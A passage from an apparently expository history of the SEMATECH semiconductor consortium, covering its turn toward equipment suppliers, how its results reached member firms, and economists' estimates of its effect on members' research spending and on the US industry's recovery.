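The article's stronger objection came from T.J. Rodgers, the head of Cypress, who called the plan "a preposterous charter". He argued that costs fall as a factory makes and sells more of a product, and that a factory that sells nothing cannot learn this way. The members' conduct gives his argument some support. They had refused to let SEMATECH sell chips because it would compete with them, and AT&T had withheld its process data, probably for the same reason. A complete manufacturing process was too close to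 the product for rivals to share.

The change left SEMATECH with machines it no longer needed, including some whose orders it could not cancel. It had paid $1.5 million for one tool, which it leased and then sold to IBM for a total of $610,000. It sold a memory tester that had cost $500,000 for $105,000. At the end of 1991 the consortium held surplus equipment that had cost $55.2 million, though much of this came from a supplier project and a switch to larger wafers rather than from the cut in the first phase.

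The obvious alternative was to spend the money on equipment suppliers. A SEMATECH study in early 1989 found that members expected to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their most advanced fabs from American firms. It concluded that American suppliers would not survive such a loss of business without a major effort to help them. Most were too small to test a machine under factory conditions. GAO reported that most had annual sales of less than $10 million, while by Intel's figures, building and equipping a fab for the newest DRAMs in 1990 cost about $360 million.

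SEMATECH let equipment suppliers install machines in its clean room and use its engineers. It awarded one kind of contract to improve existing machines and another to develop new ones. It had signed 11 contracts by September 1989 and 43 by April 1992. Its biggest effort was in lithography, where Japanese companies had more than 80 percent of the world market for the main type of printing machine by 1991. SEMATECH spent $145 million on lithography between 1988 and 1992, mainly with two American suppliers.

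Irwin and Klenow, citing a 1992 article, put spending on projects with equipment makers at under $30 million in 1989 and about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991. GAO's 1991 figure for all outside research is lower, 48 percent of the budget, probably because it sorted the spending differently. Both show a large shift toward outside work. SEMATECH's purchases of equipment for its own production lines fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990.

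Chip makers could support the same supplier more easily than they could share a recipe, because each could still keep secret how it ran the supplier's machines. But firms that paid no dues also benefited, which made it harder to explain what members received for theirs.

### Giving up first use

SEMATECH's original rules gave members a head start. A supplier that developed a machine with the consortium's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. SEMATECH also licensed its knowledge only to members for the first two years, after which other American firms could buy a licence for a nominal royalty.

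The one-year rule suited a consortium that expected to do most of its work in-house, but it hurt the suppliers SEMATECH was now trying to save. American chip makers bought about $2.2 billion of the roughly $5 billion of equipment sold worldwide in 1986. If SEMATECH's members, who had 80 percent of American capacity, made the same share of those purchases, they accounted for about a third of the world market. A small supplier would have had to keep its newest machine from the other two-thirds of the market for a year, while Japanese competitors could sell to everyone. Webre had noted in 1987 that suppliers paid for new research out of their exports.

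Suppliers and non-members objected strongly, and in 1991 SEMATECH dropped the rule. Members kept only the right to order and receive new machines first. Irwin and Klenow estimate that this put them six to nine months ahead of other buyers, but suppliers could now sell to any customer in the world once a machine was ready. SEMATECH also ended the two-year exclusive licence, which was probably worth less by then because so many of the results reached the market inside machines that anyone could buy.

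Rockwell, a member, told GAO that American suppliers had to sell to Japanese chip makers to be competitive, but that Japanese firms were so disciplined in manufacturing that the same machines might give American firms little advantage over them. The president of VLSI Research warned that SEMATECH would have a free-rider problem unless it offered members something that outsiders could not get.

### Three members leave

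LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were withdrawing from SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. According to Irwin and Klenow, all three complained that it had strayed from developing processes for more advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies.

Harris and LSI Logic told GAO that SEMATECH had not brought the returns they expected when they joined. They had wanted the original programme, with its better manufacturing methods, higher yields and lower costs, more than they wanted new machines. Micron was the only original member that did not answer GAO's questions, so its reasons are known only secondhand. As one of the last American firms making DRAMs for sale, it depended heavily on low-cost production and evidently had an interest in the programme SEMATECH had cut back.

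Harris's departure was awkward for SEMATECH because Congress had funded the consortium on grounds of national defence. By one industry estimate, Harris sold the Defense Department $240 million of integrated circuits in 1991, more than any other company.

SEMATECH had made the case for its new direction before any of the three firms left. It had told GAO that its fab was repeating members' own work and that American suppliers were in danger of disappearing. It also argued that stronger suppliers would give every American chip maker earlier access to good machines and better service. This was only a partial answer to the three firms, because they could have had those benefits without paying dues, especially once SEMATECH gave up the one-year rule. Most members were more content. Eight of the 13 that replied to GAO said they had at least broken even, although two of those had done so for the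 first time in 1991.

### The 1992 reorganisation

In 1992 SEMATECH reorganised again under William Spencer, who had replaced its founding chief executive, Robert Noyce, and adopted a new strategy known as SEMATECH II. It aimed to help members bring a new generation of manufacturing technology into their fabs every two years instead of the usual three. Flamm regards the industry roadmap as crucial to this strategy because it would direct research to whatever threatened to delay the schedule.

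SEMATECH's budget for 1993 to 1997 confirmed its shift toward suppliers. It planned to spend $1 billion, including $561 million on outside research and $375 million on internal costs. The new objectives also set a clearer limit on what members would share, which AT&T's memory chip had shown in 1989 to be necessary. SEMATECH would provide individual manufacturing steps and general methods, and each company would combine them into its own proprietary process.

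The strategy depended on a steady $200 million a year, but DARPA proposed to contribute only $80 million in 1993. Ten of the 12 remaining member companies told GAO they were unwilling to pay more to make up the difference.

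## How SEMATECH's results reached member firms

SEMATECH's work in Austin helped a member only when the member's own fab used it. Some results reached the fab built into new machines and others as manuals. Much of the rest was know-how that was hard to write down, held by the engineers who had run the tests. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *Sematech*, estimated that most knowledge of how to produce chips stays within the firm that gained it, although a significant share spreads to other firms. SEMATECH therefore relied on assignees, engineers lent by members, to do much of the work and then take what they had learned back to their firms.

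### The engineers on loan

A SEMATECH manager who needed an engineer filled in a form describing the job and the skills required. SEMATECH sent the approved forms to its members, which recruited at set times of the year. Some members advertised the posts like any internal vacancy, some used screening panels, and some asked their staff already in Austin to suggest names. SEMATECH's managers then read the résumés, interviewed the applicants they liked, and met to decide where each one would fit.

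The consortium wanted assignees with five to ten years of directly related experience who ranked in the top 10 to 15 percent of their field. GAO interviewed the senior assignees of four member companies in 1989, and one said his company also looked for about five years' service with the firm, because by then an engineer had a network of colleagues there. An assignee without such contacts would have had few people to pass results to. His company screened seven applicants for every one it sent to Austin for an interview.

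Assignees, the engineers whom member firms sent to SEMATECH, normally stayed for two years. The member went on paying the engineer's salary and SEMATECH reimbursed it, so the member mainly gave up the engineer's time. In September 1989 assignees held 181 of the posts in SEMATECH's operating divisions, or 51 percent. By March 1991 they held 212 of 336 management and technical posts, or 63 percent. They mostly worked in project teams, many of which were trying to improve a particular machine or process step. Permanent staff generally handled finance, law and personnel, where assignees would have learned little about technology to bring back to their firms.

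Members could benefit without waiting two years. According to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989), a company could consult its own assignees in Austin about any problem that particularly concerned it.

The clearest case of assignees taking a result home involved the Defense Department, which shared access to SEMATECH's technology without formally being a member. The National Security Agency and a Navy research centre both sent people to work on a new lithography machine that SEMATECH was developing with GCA, an American supplier, and were among the first to receive it. By 1992 their former assignees were overseeing lithography operations that used the machine, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992).

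Less is known about what became of the companies' assignees. Of the 41 who had left SEMATECH by June 1989, only 12 had finished their term and returned to their employers. Nine belonged to the start-up team in California and had always planned to leave if SEMATECH moved, and eight had been on temporary assignments. Another eight had retired or resigned from their companies, so those companies got nothing back. Three returned early because they did not fit in, and one left early for a job at his own company.

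For *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), GAO interviewed 19 of the 79 assignees who had returned to their companies between June 1990 and May 1991. Fourteen called the posting valuable or very valuable, and 13 said the same of its effect on their careers in the company. Almost all said they would have accepted the posting again. The interviews left out anyone who had used it to find a job elsewhere instead of returning.

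### Why a firm might send its second best

Members had a reason to keep their best engineers at home. An outstanding engineer in Austin produced results for every member, while the same engineer on the company's own production line worked for that company alone. SEMATECH could set dues by formula but not the quality of the engineers members sent, so a company could pay its full dues and still free-ride by sending people it would not miss. A company also had to worry that SEMATECH would hire a good engineer away.

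SEMATECH dealt with the second worry by promising not to hire an assignee permanently unless the member agreed. It relied on interviews to keep up the quality of assignees, although its employment manager told GAO that it had turned down only a handful of applicants. GAO also reviewed the files of 20 randomly chosen assignees. Ten had received at least one rating of "outstanding" from an interviewer, four had no evaluation on file, and six had received nothing better than "acceptable". Five of those six had joined in late 1988 or January 1989. SEMATECH's staff grew from 40 to 400 during 1988, and it was probably less selective while it had so many posts to fill.

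The careers of returning assignees mattered more in the long run. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer expected good engineers to keep applying only if those who returned to their companies got good jobs. One senior assignee said that all four people who had returned to his company had moved into positions he considered advancements. At a symposium on SEMATECH, recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, the Berkeley economist David Mowery later praised the consortium for getting firms to contribute high-quality people. He added that putting returning assignees on a fast track could change a company's whole relationship with a consortium. He also mentioned tentative evidence that SEMATECH's assignees had fared differently from those in Japan's VLSI project, but did not say how.

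A company that sent SEMATECH a weak engineer also hurt itself, because that engineer would bring less back. This was probably SEMATECH's best protection against being sent weak engineers, but it worked only as long as companies expected to find something in Austin worth bringing back.

### Blueprints, machines and meetings

SEMATECH's first delivery to its members was the design of its own factory. Three assignees experienced in building fabs had planned the factory after more than 20 workshops with members and suppliers. It was built in 32 weeks, while a similar plant typically took two years. In November 1988 each member received a package of blueprints, specifications, schedules and manuals, and more than 200 people came to Austin for a three-day workshop. SEMATECH followed up with an 11-hour video and written answers to 194 questions. Participants complained that the factory tour was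 too sketchy and that they should have had the printed material beforehand.

SEMATECH officials told GAO that six members planned to copy its clean-room technology in new or upgraded fabs and that all 14 would use parts of it. This information was easy to share because a clean room's air and water systems reveal little about the chips a company makes there. AT&T would not let SEMATECH pass on its memory-chip process, which revealed a great deal about the company's chips.

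As SEMATECH shifted its money to equipment suppliers, more of its results reached members as improved machines. A member could buy one without having sent anyone to work on it, though a company that had followed the tests would know better how to run it. SEMATECH also helped suppliers decide what to build. Silicon Valley Group, which made machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive film, was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once because its customers had asked for different modifications. A SEMATECH team ranked the requests, which saved nine months of development. The first ten subsystems became the standard machine.

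Members also met through SEMATECH's 14 technical advisory boards, which typically convened four times a year, and in 1989 SEMATECH received an average of five visitors a day from member companies. Before SEMATECH, antitrust worries had kept chip makers from talking openly except at certain conferences. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled at the National Research Council symposium that once the companies could talk, they discovered they were pursuing essentially the same problems and could avoid some duplication and blind alleys in their own research. In many cases, members found that they had been guarding similar trade secrets. Several told GAO that this forum was one of SEMATECH's most important contributions.

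Cooperation took time to develop. *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry* (Browning, Beyer and Shetler, 1995) draws on observation, interviews and archives to describe an early period of disorder and ambiguity at the consortium. One cause, by Moore's account, was that some companies had joined to receive the next generation of technology and others to do joint research on manufacturing, so they disagreed about what SEMATECH was supposed to deliver. *The Structuring of Shared Voluntary Standards in the US Semiconductor Industry* (Browning and Beyer, 1998), from the same research, identifies agreement on common standards as an important outcome of the participants' efforts. Standards suited a group of rivals because each company gained when suppliers stopped building a different version of the same machine for every customer.

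### From a test in Austin to a purchase order

The cost-of-ownership model is an example of a SEMATECH result that reached a member's fab. It is a standard way of calculating the full cost of a machine from its purchase price, its operating costs and its effect on yield. The effect on yield is easy to overlook, but a machine that ruins a wafer late in production wastes the money spent on every earlier step.

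The calculation needs good data about the machine, and SEMATECH had a standard procedure for getting it. Engineers first ran statistically designed experiments, varying several settings to find the combination that worked best. They then ran the machine for a long time without a break, in what they called a marathon, to test its reliability. GAO reported that one member had adopted both steps for its own use.

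In an invented example, a member uses the results to compare two machines that deposit the same metal film. Each lasts five years and costs $300,000 a year to run. Machine A costs $1 million and ruins 1 percent of its wafers, while machine B costs $1.6 million and ruins 0.5 percent. Each wafer is worth $500 when it reaches either machine.

| Fab's yearly output | Machine | Purchase price per year | Running costs | Ruined wafers | Total per year | Cost per wafer |
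|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 wafers | A | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $10.00 |
| 100,000 wafers | B | $320,000 | $300,000 | $250,000 | $870,000 | $8.70 |
| 40,000 wafers | A | $200,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 | $17.50 |
| 40,000 wafers | B | $320,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $720,000 | $18.00 |

The busy fab should buy the expensive machine and the small fab the cheap one. If the small fab's wafers were worth $1,000 each, it should buy the expensive machine too. SEMATECH could measure how a machine performed, but only the member knew its output and what its wafers were worth. This division probably helps explain why the model spread so easily, since rivals could all use the same method without telling each other anything about their factories.

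At least eight of the 13 members that answered GAO in 1992 had adopted the model, and more than 100 suppliers had asked for the software. SEMATECH also used the model to value its own projects. Its improvements to a Genus machine that deposits tungsten on wafers saved more than $2 million per machine per year if the machine ran at full capacity. Improvements to an Applied Materials machine that etches tungsten saved $180,000. A fab that ran the Genus machine below full capacity would have saved less, so these figures are best read as upper limits.

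Texas Instruments told GAO that, according to the model, defective wafers often cost far more than buying and operating a machine. It also reported that a new way of clamping the wafer in Applied Materials' tungsten machines had halved the defects. If ruined wafers also fell by half in the example above, the busy fab would save $250,000 a year on machine A and recover the machine's purchase price in four years.

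### What members' executives told GAO

Between October 1990 and March 1991, GAO interviewed seven of the 14 company representatives on SEMATECH's Executive Technical Advisory Board, which reviewed the research programme. They came from AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. GAO chose them for their availability and to cover different kinds and sizes of business. Their answers appear in GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991).

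Five of the seven said the channel that worked best was personal contact through assignees. One preferred workshops and seminars, and one written reports. All seven said that SEMATECH's results had improved their companies' operations. Four had adopted its methods for evaluating and improving equipment, two its factory designs, and two its tools for controlling defects and managing yield. Their examples also included software for modelling a factory and a system that used ozone to control bacteria in a fab's water.

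SEMATECH was only beginning to affect what member firms bought. Two companies were considering important American machines that they would not have looked at before, and another had put off a purchase for three fabs to evaluate a machine improved at SEMATECH. Three had not changed their plans but thought they probably would. The seventh already bought 90 percent of its equipment from American firms.

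The worst news was about lithography. GCA's new machine was behind schedule and still had problems with its lens. A second project, with Silicon Valley Group, had started late because the business was being sold while SEMATECH was trying to award the contract. None of the seven was sure either supplier would sell enough machines to compete in the world market. Three feared GCA would miss the period when chip makers were choosing equipment for the next generation, while three others thought the project had at least given GCA a chance it had not had before. One pointed out that Nikon of Japan had needed ten years to take a significant share of the market from GCA.

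Delays were common in other important projects too. In late 1990, members judged that 17 of the 57 active projects were two to five and a half months late. Ten of those 17 were among the 23 that the advisory board had marked as high priority. Difficult projects may be more likely to run late, but members most wanted the results of these high-priority projects.

By mid-1992 the lithography projects had produced machines. Digital Equipment planned to use GCA's machine in a new fab, and at least two other members had bought a more advanced version to develop their next processes. Silicon Valley Group unveiled its machine that June. Neither supplier had yet shown that it could win back a large share of the market.

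The seven executives had a stake in the programme because they sat on the board that set its priorities, and GAO had not yet interviewed the other seven companies' representatives. The executives' general satisfaction also did not reliably predict what their companies would do. LSI Logic's representative was one of the seven who reported improvements, but the company announced that it was leaving less than a year after the interviews ended.

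### What a firm needed at home

Members benefited unequally from the same programme partly because each needed engineers, whom SEMATECH could not supply, to fit a new step into its own process and retest everything the change affected. Management researchers call the ability to recognise and use outside knowledge "absorptive capacity", and a firm generally builds it by doing its own research. Shared research therefore could not fully replace a member's laboratory, and a firm that cut its own research to pay its dues would have found the results harder to use.

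How soon a member used SEMATECH's results could also depend on when it next built or expanded a fab, because chip makers do not usually replace a working machine just because a better one exists. Companies that were already building could act at once. Motorola told GAO that American suppliers would provide almost 80 percent of the equipment in a new fab, although it had originally expected to buy most of it abroad. Intel planned to buy $150 million of American equipment and materials that it would otherwise have bought from foreign suppliers. An engineer who returned from Austin to a company with no new fab planned might have had to wait years to use what he had learned.

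Member firms could adopt SEMATECH's equipment improvements more easily if they already owned the machines involved. One of the seven executives said his company had adopted virtually all the results of SEMATECH's equipment improvement programme because it already ran nearly all the machines the programme covered. A company that used other suppliers would have had to buy new machines first.

Companies with more assignees also had an advantage. In March 1991 each member had between two and 38 people in Austin, broadly in line with what it paid. SEMATECH had 54 projects under way at the start of that year. A member with 38 assignees could have followed most of them through its own staff, while a member with two had to rely on reports, visits and advisory boards for nearly everything. Every member could get the documents, but most of the executives thought people were the best channel.

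How much a firm benefited depended on what it wanted from SEMATECH as well as on its size, as the complaints of Harris and LSI Logic had shown. NCR was never one of the largest chipmakers, but it reported that the consortium's programmes had brought new technology into its manufacturing 9 to 12 months sooner.

American chip makers that had not joined SEMATECH gained the least from it. GAO interviewed executives at ten of these firms, most of them small, and found that they had generally received slight benefits at most, even though SEMATECH's suppliers could by then sell to anyone. The improved machines were only just reaching the market, so the benefits might have grown later. Four of the ten said they would benefit most from information about the research and access to SEMATECH's seminars, workshops and technical papers, which members already had.

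## 1993 to 2003: economists measure what SEMATECH achieved

Executives could tell GAO whether they were pleased with SEMATECH, but they could not know how their companies would have done without it. Economists tried to find out from members' estimates, company accounts and share prices. In 2003 Flamm and Wang counted only three studies they considered at all rigorous, all from the mid-1990s. The best known found that members had cut their research spending, and economists disagreed about what that meant.

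### What members thought the results were worth

Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan estimated what members had earned on the money they put into a sample of SEMATECH projects finished by April 1993. They used members' estimates of what the results were worth to calculate an internal rate of return, which is the interest rate an investment would have to pay to do as well as the project. A project that costs $10 million and brings in $12 million a year later has a rate of return of 20 percent.

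Members had never consistently tracked what they gained from SEMATECH. Some estimated their gains and others would not, and the researchers counted any gain without an estimate as zero. Suppose a $10 million project serves ten members, and six of them report that they each gained $1.5 million within a year. The recorded gain is $9 million, a loss of 10 percent. If the other four each gained as much, the true gain is $15 million, a return of 50 percent.

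Link, Teece and Finan therefore thought that their rates were probably too low. But the rates may also have been biased upwards, because companies that had paid dues for years had a reason to remember the benefits generously, and a sample of finished projects leaves out any that SEMATECH abandoned. Such studies were rare. Link and Finan (1997), in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, blamed this on consortium managers and member companies, who expected evaluations to be cumbersome and lack rigour.

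Irwin and Klenow cite a 1992 press report that Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, in return for paying about $17 million a year. Five years of payments at that rate would total $85 million. But Intel might have made some of the same improvements by itself, at its own expense, and a rate of return to members does not measure how much of SEMATECH's research was new.

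### Would members spend more or less?

Irwin and Klenow studied SEMATECH's effect on its members' total research spending, including dues. They thought the consortium could change that spending in two ways.

Under the "commitment" hypothesis, SEMATECH binds its members to jointly fund research with large spillovers, which each would otherwise leave to the others. Their research spending therefore rises, by at most their combined dues of about $100 million a year.

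Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members were already doing the research and duplicating each other's work. If SEMATECH tests an etching machine once in Austin, up to 14 companies no longer need to test it themselves, so they learn as much as before while spending less.

Irwin and Klenow argued that the government has a reason to fund SEMATECH only if SEMATECH commits its members to research whose benefits mostly spill over to other companies. A company is better off staying out and letting others pay for such research, so it needs an inducement to join. Federal money and early access to new machines provided one. If SEMATECH instead saves its members money, they have enough reason to set it up themselves.

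SEMATECH's choice of projects looks more like sharing. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80 percent of its research money went to projects that aimed to produce usable results within one to three years. *Collaborative R&D*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a horizon of three to five years but makes the same point. Members would probably have done much of this near-term work anyway. Economists had expected consortia to take on long-range research because members could capture its spillovers, but most consortia had not.

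### The effective-research model

Irwin and Klenow expressed the sharing hypothesis as a formula for the knowledge a member gets from all the research it has access to:

RE = RI + (1 + λ)θRS

- RE is the firm's effective research, the amount of its own research that would have produced the same knowledge.
- RI is what the firm spends on research outside the consortium.
- RS is the total that all members pay into SEMATECH.
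- λ is the government's contribution for each dollar from members. It is 1 if the government matches them dollar for dollar.
- θ is the usefulness of SEMATECH's research to this firm. If θ is 0.1, a dollar spent in Austin is worth as much to the firm as 10 cents spent in its own laboratory.

The dues do not change the firm's return on an additional dollar of research, so the firm aims for the same effective research as before and cuts its own research by the full value of what it gets from SEMATECH.

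Suppose that 14 identical members each have $1 billion in sales and pay dues of 1 percent, and that θ is 0.1.

| For each firm ($m) | With federal matching | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH's total budget | 280 | 140 |
| Value to the firm, and cut in its own research | 28 | 14 |
| Dues | 10 | 10 |
| Fall in the firm's total research spending | 18 | 4 |

In general, with matching, the firm cuts its own research by 28θ percent of sales. Its total research spending falls by (28θ − 1) percent of sales, because it still pays the dues. Irwin and Klenow's article instead has independent research falling by (28θ − 1) percent of sales and total spending by 28(θ − 1) percent, which at a θ of 0.1 would be a rise of 25 percent of sales. This looks like a slip, because a footnote in the same article uses the right version to calculate that a firm spending 10 percent of sales on research would stop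 doing its own once θ passed 10/28, or 0.36. Members still did most of their research themselves, so θ had to be well below 0.36. The slip does not affect the article's estimates, which come from company accounts.

The formula also allows firms to differ. If SEMATECH were equally useful to all of them, all but the smallest should have joined, but many never did. Irwin and Klenow suggest that the companies that left had low values of θ.

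### Six members and 65 other firms

To see what members did, Irwin and Klenow collected the financial accounts of 71 American companies whose main business was semiconductors, for as many years from 1970 to 1993 as they could. The sample included only six of SEMATECH's 14 members: AMD, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. The others, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, mainly sold other things.

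SEMATECH's members spent 10.5 percent of their sales on research before 1988 and 11.4 percent afterwards. At other firms the share rose much faster, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. New, research-heavy companies entering the industry could explain some of that rise, so the economists gave each firm its own baseline. They also allowed for the firm's age, its research spending the year before, and anything that affected the whole industry in a given year, such as a slump.

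After these adjustments, members' research spending was lower than the comparison predicted by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. The result held when the economists left out Intel or moved the starting date by a year. They took 1.4 percent as typical, and since the six members had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, the reduction came to about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the research spending of all 71 firms. Irwin and Klenow concluded that the evidence favoured the sharing hypothesis, but acknowledged that they had not explicitly tested the two hypotheses.

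The estimate is surprisingly large for a consortium of SEMATECH's size. With dues of between $1 million and $15 million each, the six firms together paid between $6 million and $90 million. To end up spending $300 million less, they must have cut their own research by $306 million to $390 million, or $51 million to $65 million each. SEMATECH's whole budget was only about $200 million, so each dollar must have replaced 26 to 33 cents of research at each of the six firms. LSI Logic and Micron, two of the six, left in 1992 complaining about the programme.

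Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 current and former members how SEMATECH had affected their research budgets. Of the five that replied, two said it had let them spend less, and three said it had made no difference to the total.

Part of the $300 million may therefore have another cause. Giving each firm its own baseline removes lasting differences between firms but not differences in their trends. If firms outside SEMATECH were raising their research spending for reasons of their own, members would look as if they had cut back. The economists also tried to correct for the fact that members chose to join by using firm size to predict membership, but size was too weak a predictor to help. Nor could they measure SEMATECH's effect on firms outside it, because the yearly adjustments remove any such effect.

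The same method gave less clear results for other outcomes. Members' profits rose relative to other firms' by 5 to 7 percent of sales, or 2 to 5 percent of assets. The economists called this broadly consistent with savings on research, but those savings were 1.4 percent of sales, too little to account for the gain. They found no reliable effect on investment.

Productivity data could have distinguished between the two hypotheses. If SEMATECH added research, members' productivity should have grown faster than other firms', and if it only removed duplication, there should have been no difference. Members' output per worker grew by 9.6 percent a year before 1988 and 13.1 percent afterwards, while other firms' growth slipped from 9.2 to 8.9 percent. This pattern fits the commitment hypothesis, but growth varied so much from year to year that Irwin and Klenow could not rule out chance.

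### Flamm and Wang rerun the numbers

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. In the published table, the labels for research relative to sales and research relative to assets were swapped. With the labels corrected, the estimate that gives large companies more weight was a fall in research spending equal to 1.5 percent of sales, close to the figure Irwin and Klenow had used.

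The estimate that counts every company equally is harder to settle. The original article reports a fall equal to 1.04 percent of sales, while Flamm and Wang say it should be 0.0104 percent. The digits match, so somebody probably misplaced a decimal point. When Flamm and Wang applied the same method to smaller groups of the original companies, the equally weighted estimates ranged from a fall of 0.7 percent to a rise of 0.1 percent, which makes their figure more plausible. If they are right, the saving appears only when large companies dominate the average.

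Flamm and Wang also found that 12 of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors, another ten designed chips but did not manufacture them, and 11 made only simple components such as single transistors. They therefore repeated the analysis on narrower groups, then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998. The table gives their weighted estimates of how membership changed research spending as a percentage of sales, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

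| Firms compared | Data to | Effect in the same year | Effect once spending has fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad-line chip makers | 1993 | −1.3 (0.9) | −2.0 (1.4) |
| Plus makers of specialised chips | 1993 | −1.5 (0.6) | −2.3 (0.9) |
| Plus firms that only design chips | 1993 | −1.2 (0.6) | −1.9 (0.9) |
| Broad-line chip makers | 1998 | −2.3 (1.1) | −8.7 (4.9) |
| Plus makers of specialised chips | 1998 | −2.3 (1.0) | −4.6 (1.9) |
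| Plus firms that only design chips | 1998 | −3.7 (1.2) | −4.0 (1.3) |

The figures in the last column are larger because a company adjusts its research budget gradually, so a cut in one year carries over into the next. Irwin and Klenow had reported only the immediate effect.

All the weighted estimates are negative, but they vary too much for any one of them to be trusted. A fall of 8.7 percent of sales implies that members, who spent about 11 percent, would have spent about 20 percent without SEMATECH. With equal weights, estimates from the longer data range from a rise of 1.2 percent to a fall of 6.5 percent. Flamm and Wang considered a method based on year-to-year changes statistically sounder, but its standard errors were too large for them to draw a conclusion.

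They also looked at equipment suppliers, which were receiving much of SEMATECH's money by the early 1990s. Suppliers that joined its partner organisation, SEMI/SEMATECH, seemed to spend slightly more on research than other suppliers, but this difference could also have been due to chance.

Flamm and Wang concluded that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. They had little confidence in the method because it assumes that each company's research spending as a share of sales stays roughly constant relative to the industry's, which is not true of real companies.

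### How investors reacted

In a 1996 doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas, John Horrigan looked at share prices instead. He used an event study, which compares a company's value just before and after a piece of news. If investors think a new manufacturing technique will raise a company's profits, its shares should rise when they hear about it.

As Flamm and Wang summarise his results, SEMATECH's technical announcements strongly raised the value of members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard, Rockwell and AT&T. The announcements did little for companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, Texas Instruments and AMD. Companies outside SEMATECH also seemed to gain somewhat.

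Competition could explain this pattern. If every chip maker's costs fall, chip makers have to cut their prices, and the companies that buy or use the chips keep much of the gain. If so, Irwin and Klenow would have studied the wrong members, since they left out the companies that gained most in Horrigan's study. But Irwin and Klenow did find higher profits at the companies whose shares hardly reacted.

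An event study depends on the announcement being news and on investors understanding it. Members usually knew about a result well before SEMATECH announced it, and few investors could judge an improvement to an etching machine. The companies that gained most were also large and diversified, so the cost of making chips was one of many things that affected their value.

### Whether taxpayers should have paid

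Drawing on the research, Klenow told Reason magazine that SEMATECH "is not worth the government money put into it" (*No Thanks For Sharing*). The published paper was more careful, and called its results a small step towards estimating SEMATECH's value to society.

His conclusion does follow from the effective-research model. Suppose again that SEMATECH has 14 identical members. If θ is above 1/14, about 0.07, each dollar SEMATECH spends replaces more than a dollar of members' own research, and they gain even if they pay for everything themselves, so a subsidy is unnecessary. If θ is below 0.07, each dollar replaces less than a dollar of research. Federal matching could still make membership worthwhile down to a θ of about 0.04, but only by paying for waste.

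Flamm and Wang objected that the argument depends on SEMATECH's research replacing members' own. SEMATECH may instead have made members' own research more worthwhile. For example, two companies might each need to do $60 million of preliminary research before spending $30 million on a product of their own that would bring in $80 million. Neither goes ahead alone, because it would spend $90 million to earn $80 million. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $60 million and both go ahead. Sharing costs alone raises total research spending from zero to $120 million.

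A subsidy can be justified in this case too. If each product would bring in only $55 million, splitting the work is not enough. If the government pays half of the preliminary research, each company spends $45 million and both go ahead. The total research cost is $120 million and the companies earn $110 million, so the subsidy is worthwhile if buyers of the products gain more than $10 million beyond what they pay. Kenneth Arrow had pointed out in 1962 that a company usually cannot charge every buyer the full value of an invention, so it may do too little research even if rivals can copy nothing. Later economists showed that companies racing for a patent can also do too much research.

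Flamm and Wang also objected that a fall in spending does not rule out commitment, because companies that coordinate their budgets may spend less when spillovers are small, as the example of the two chip makers showed. They added that savings from sharing may attract new companies into the industry, and their research would offset some of the cuts.

SEMATECH argued that it deserved public money because outsiders benefited. Its chairman, William Spencer, said in 1993 that improved machines were available to every American company, whether or not it was a member. Irwin and Klenow accepted that such spillovers could justify a subsidy. The argument grew stronger when SEMATECH ended its members' one-year head start on new machines. But suppliers could also sell the machines abroad, so the benefits were not limited to American companies. According to Irwin and Klenow, however, the economist Cohen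 argued in 1994 that a consortium covering only part of an industry harms the companies left out.

The government had paid for SEMATECH in the name of national defence, and Benzmiller (2011), in *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs*, examined what the Defense Department got in return. He concluded that it got nothing tangible, because the way Congress funded SEMATECH gave DARPA no control over the research. DARPA had wanted more work on custom chips and advanced lithography. Benzmiller overstates this a little, since two defence bodies were early recipients of SEMATECH's new lithography machine. He also relied on interviews with five people, of whom only Spencer came from the industry's side.

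### Why American chip makers recovered

American firms' share of the world chip market later recovered from 37 percent in 1989 to about half. One member told Irwin and Klenow that SEMATECH was "a key ingredient in the resurgence of the U.S. industry". GAO concluded in 1992 that SEMATECH showed how such a consortium could improve an industry's technological position. At a later symposium recorded by the National Academies, a speaker credited it with industry-wide testing of machines, common standards and the roadmap, and said that it had not weakened competition between its members. According to the National Academies, other governments were convinced enough to copy SEMATECH. Flamm and Wang report that it strongly influenced a new generation of Japanese consortia in the mid-1990s.

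The timing of SEMATECH's work does not fit the industry's recovery very well. Profits across the American industry began to recover in 1988, but SEMATECH did not complete its first chips until March 1989, and new knowledge usually takes at least a year to raise productivity. Savings from avoiding duplicated research could have come sooner, but they were too small to explain the recovery.

Irwin and Klenow thought three other changes might explain most of it. The first was a steep fall in the dollar at about the time SEMATECH began. If the dollar drops from 200 yen to 150, a $10 American chip becomes a quarter cheaper in Japan, while Japanese chips become more expensive in America.

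The second was the 1986 trade agreement with Japan on memory chip prices. It especially helped Micron and Texas Instruments because they still made DRAMs for sale. Both were SEMATECH members in the economists' sample, so some of the members' extra profit may have come from the agreement.

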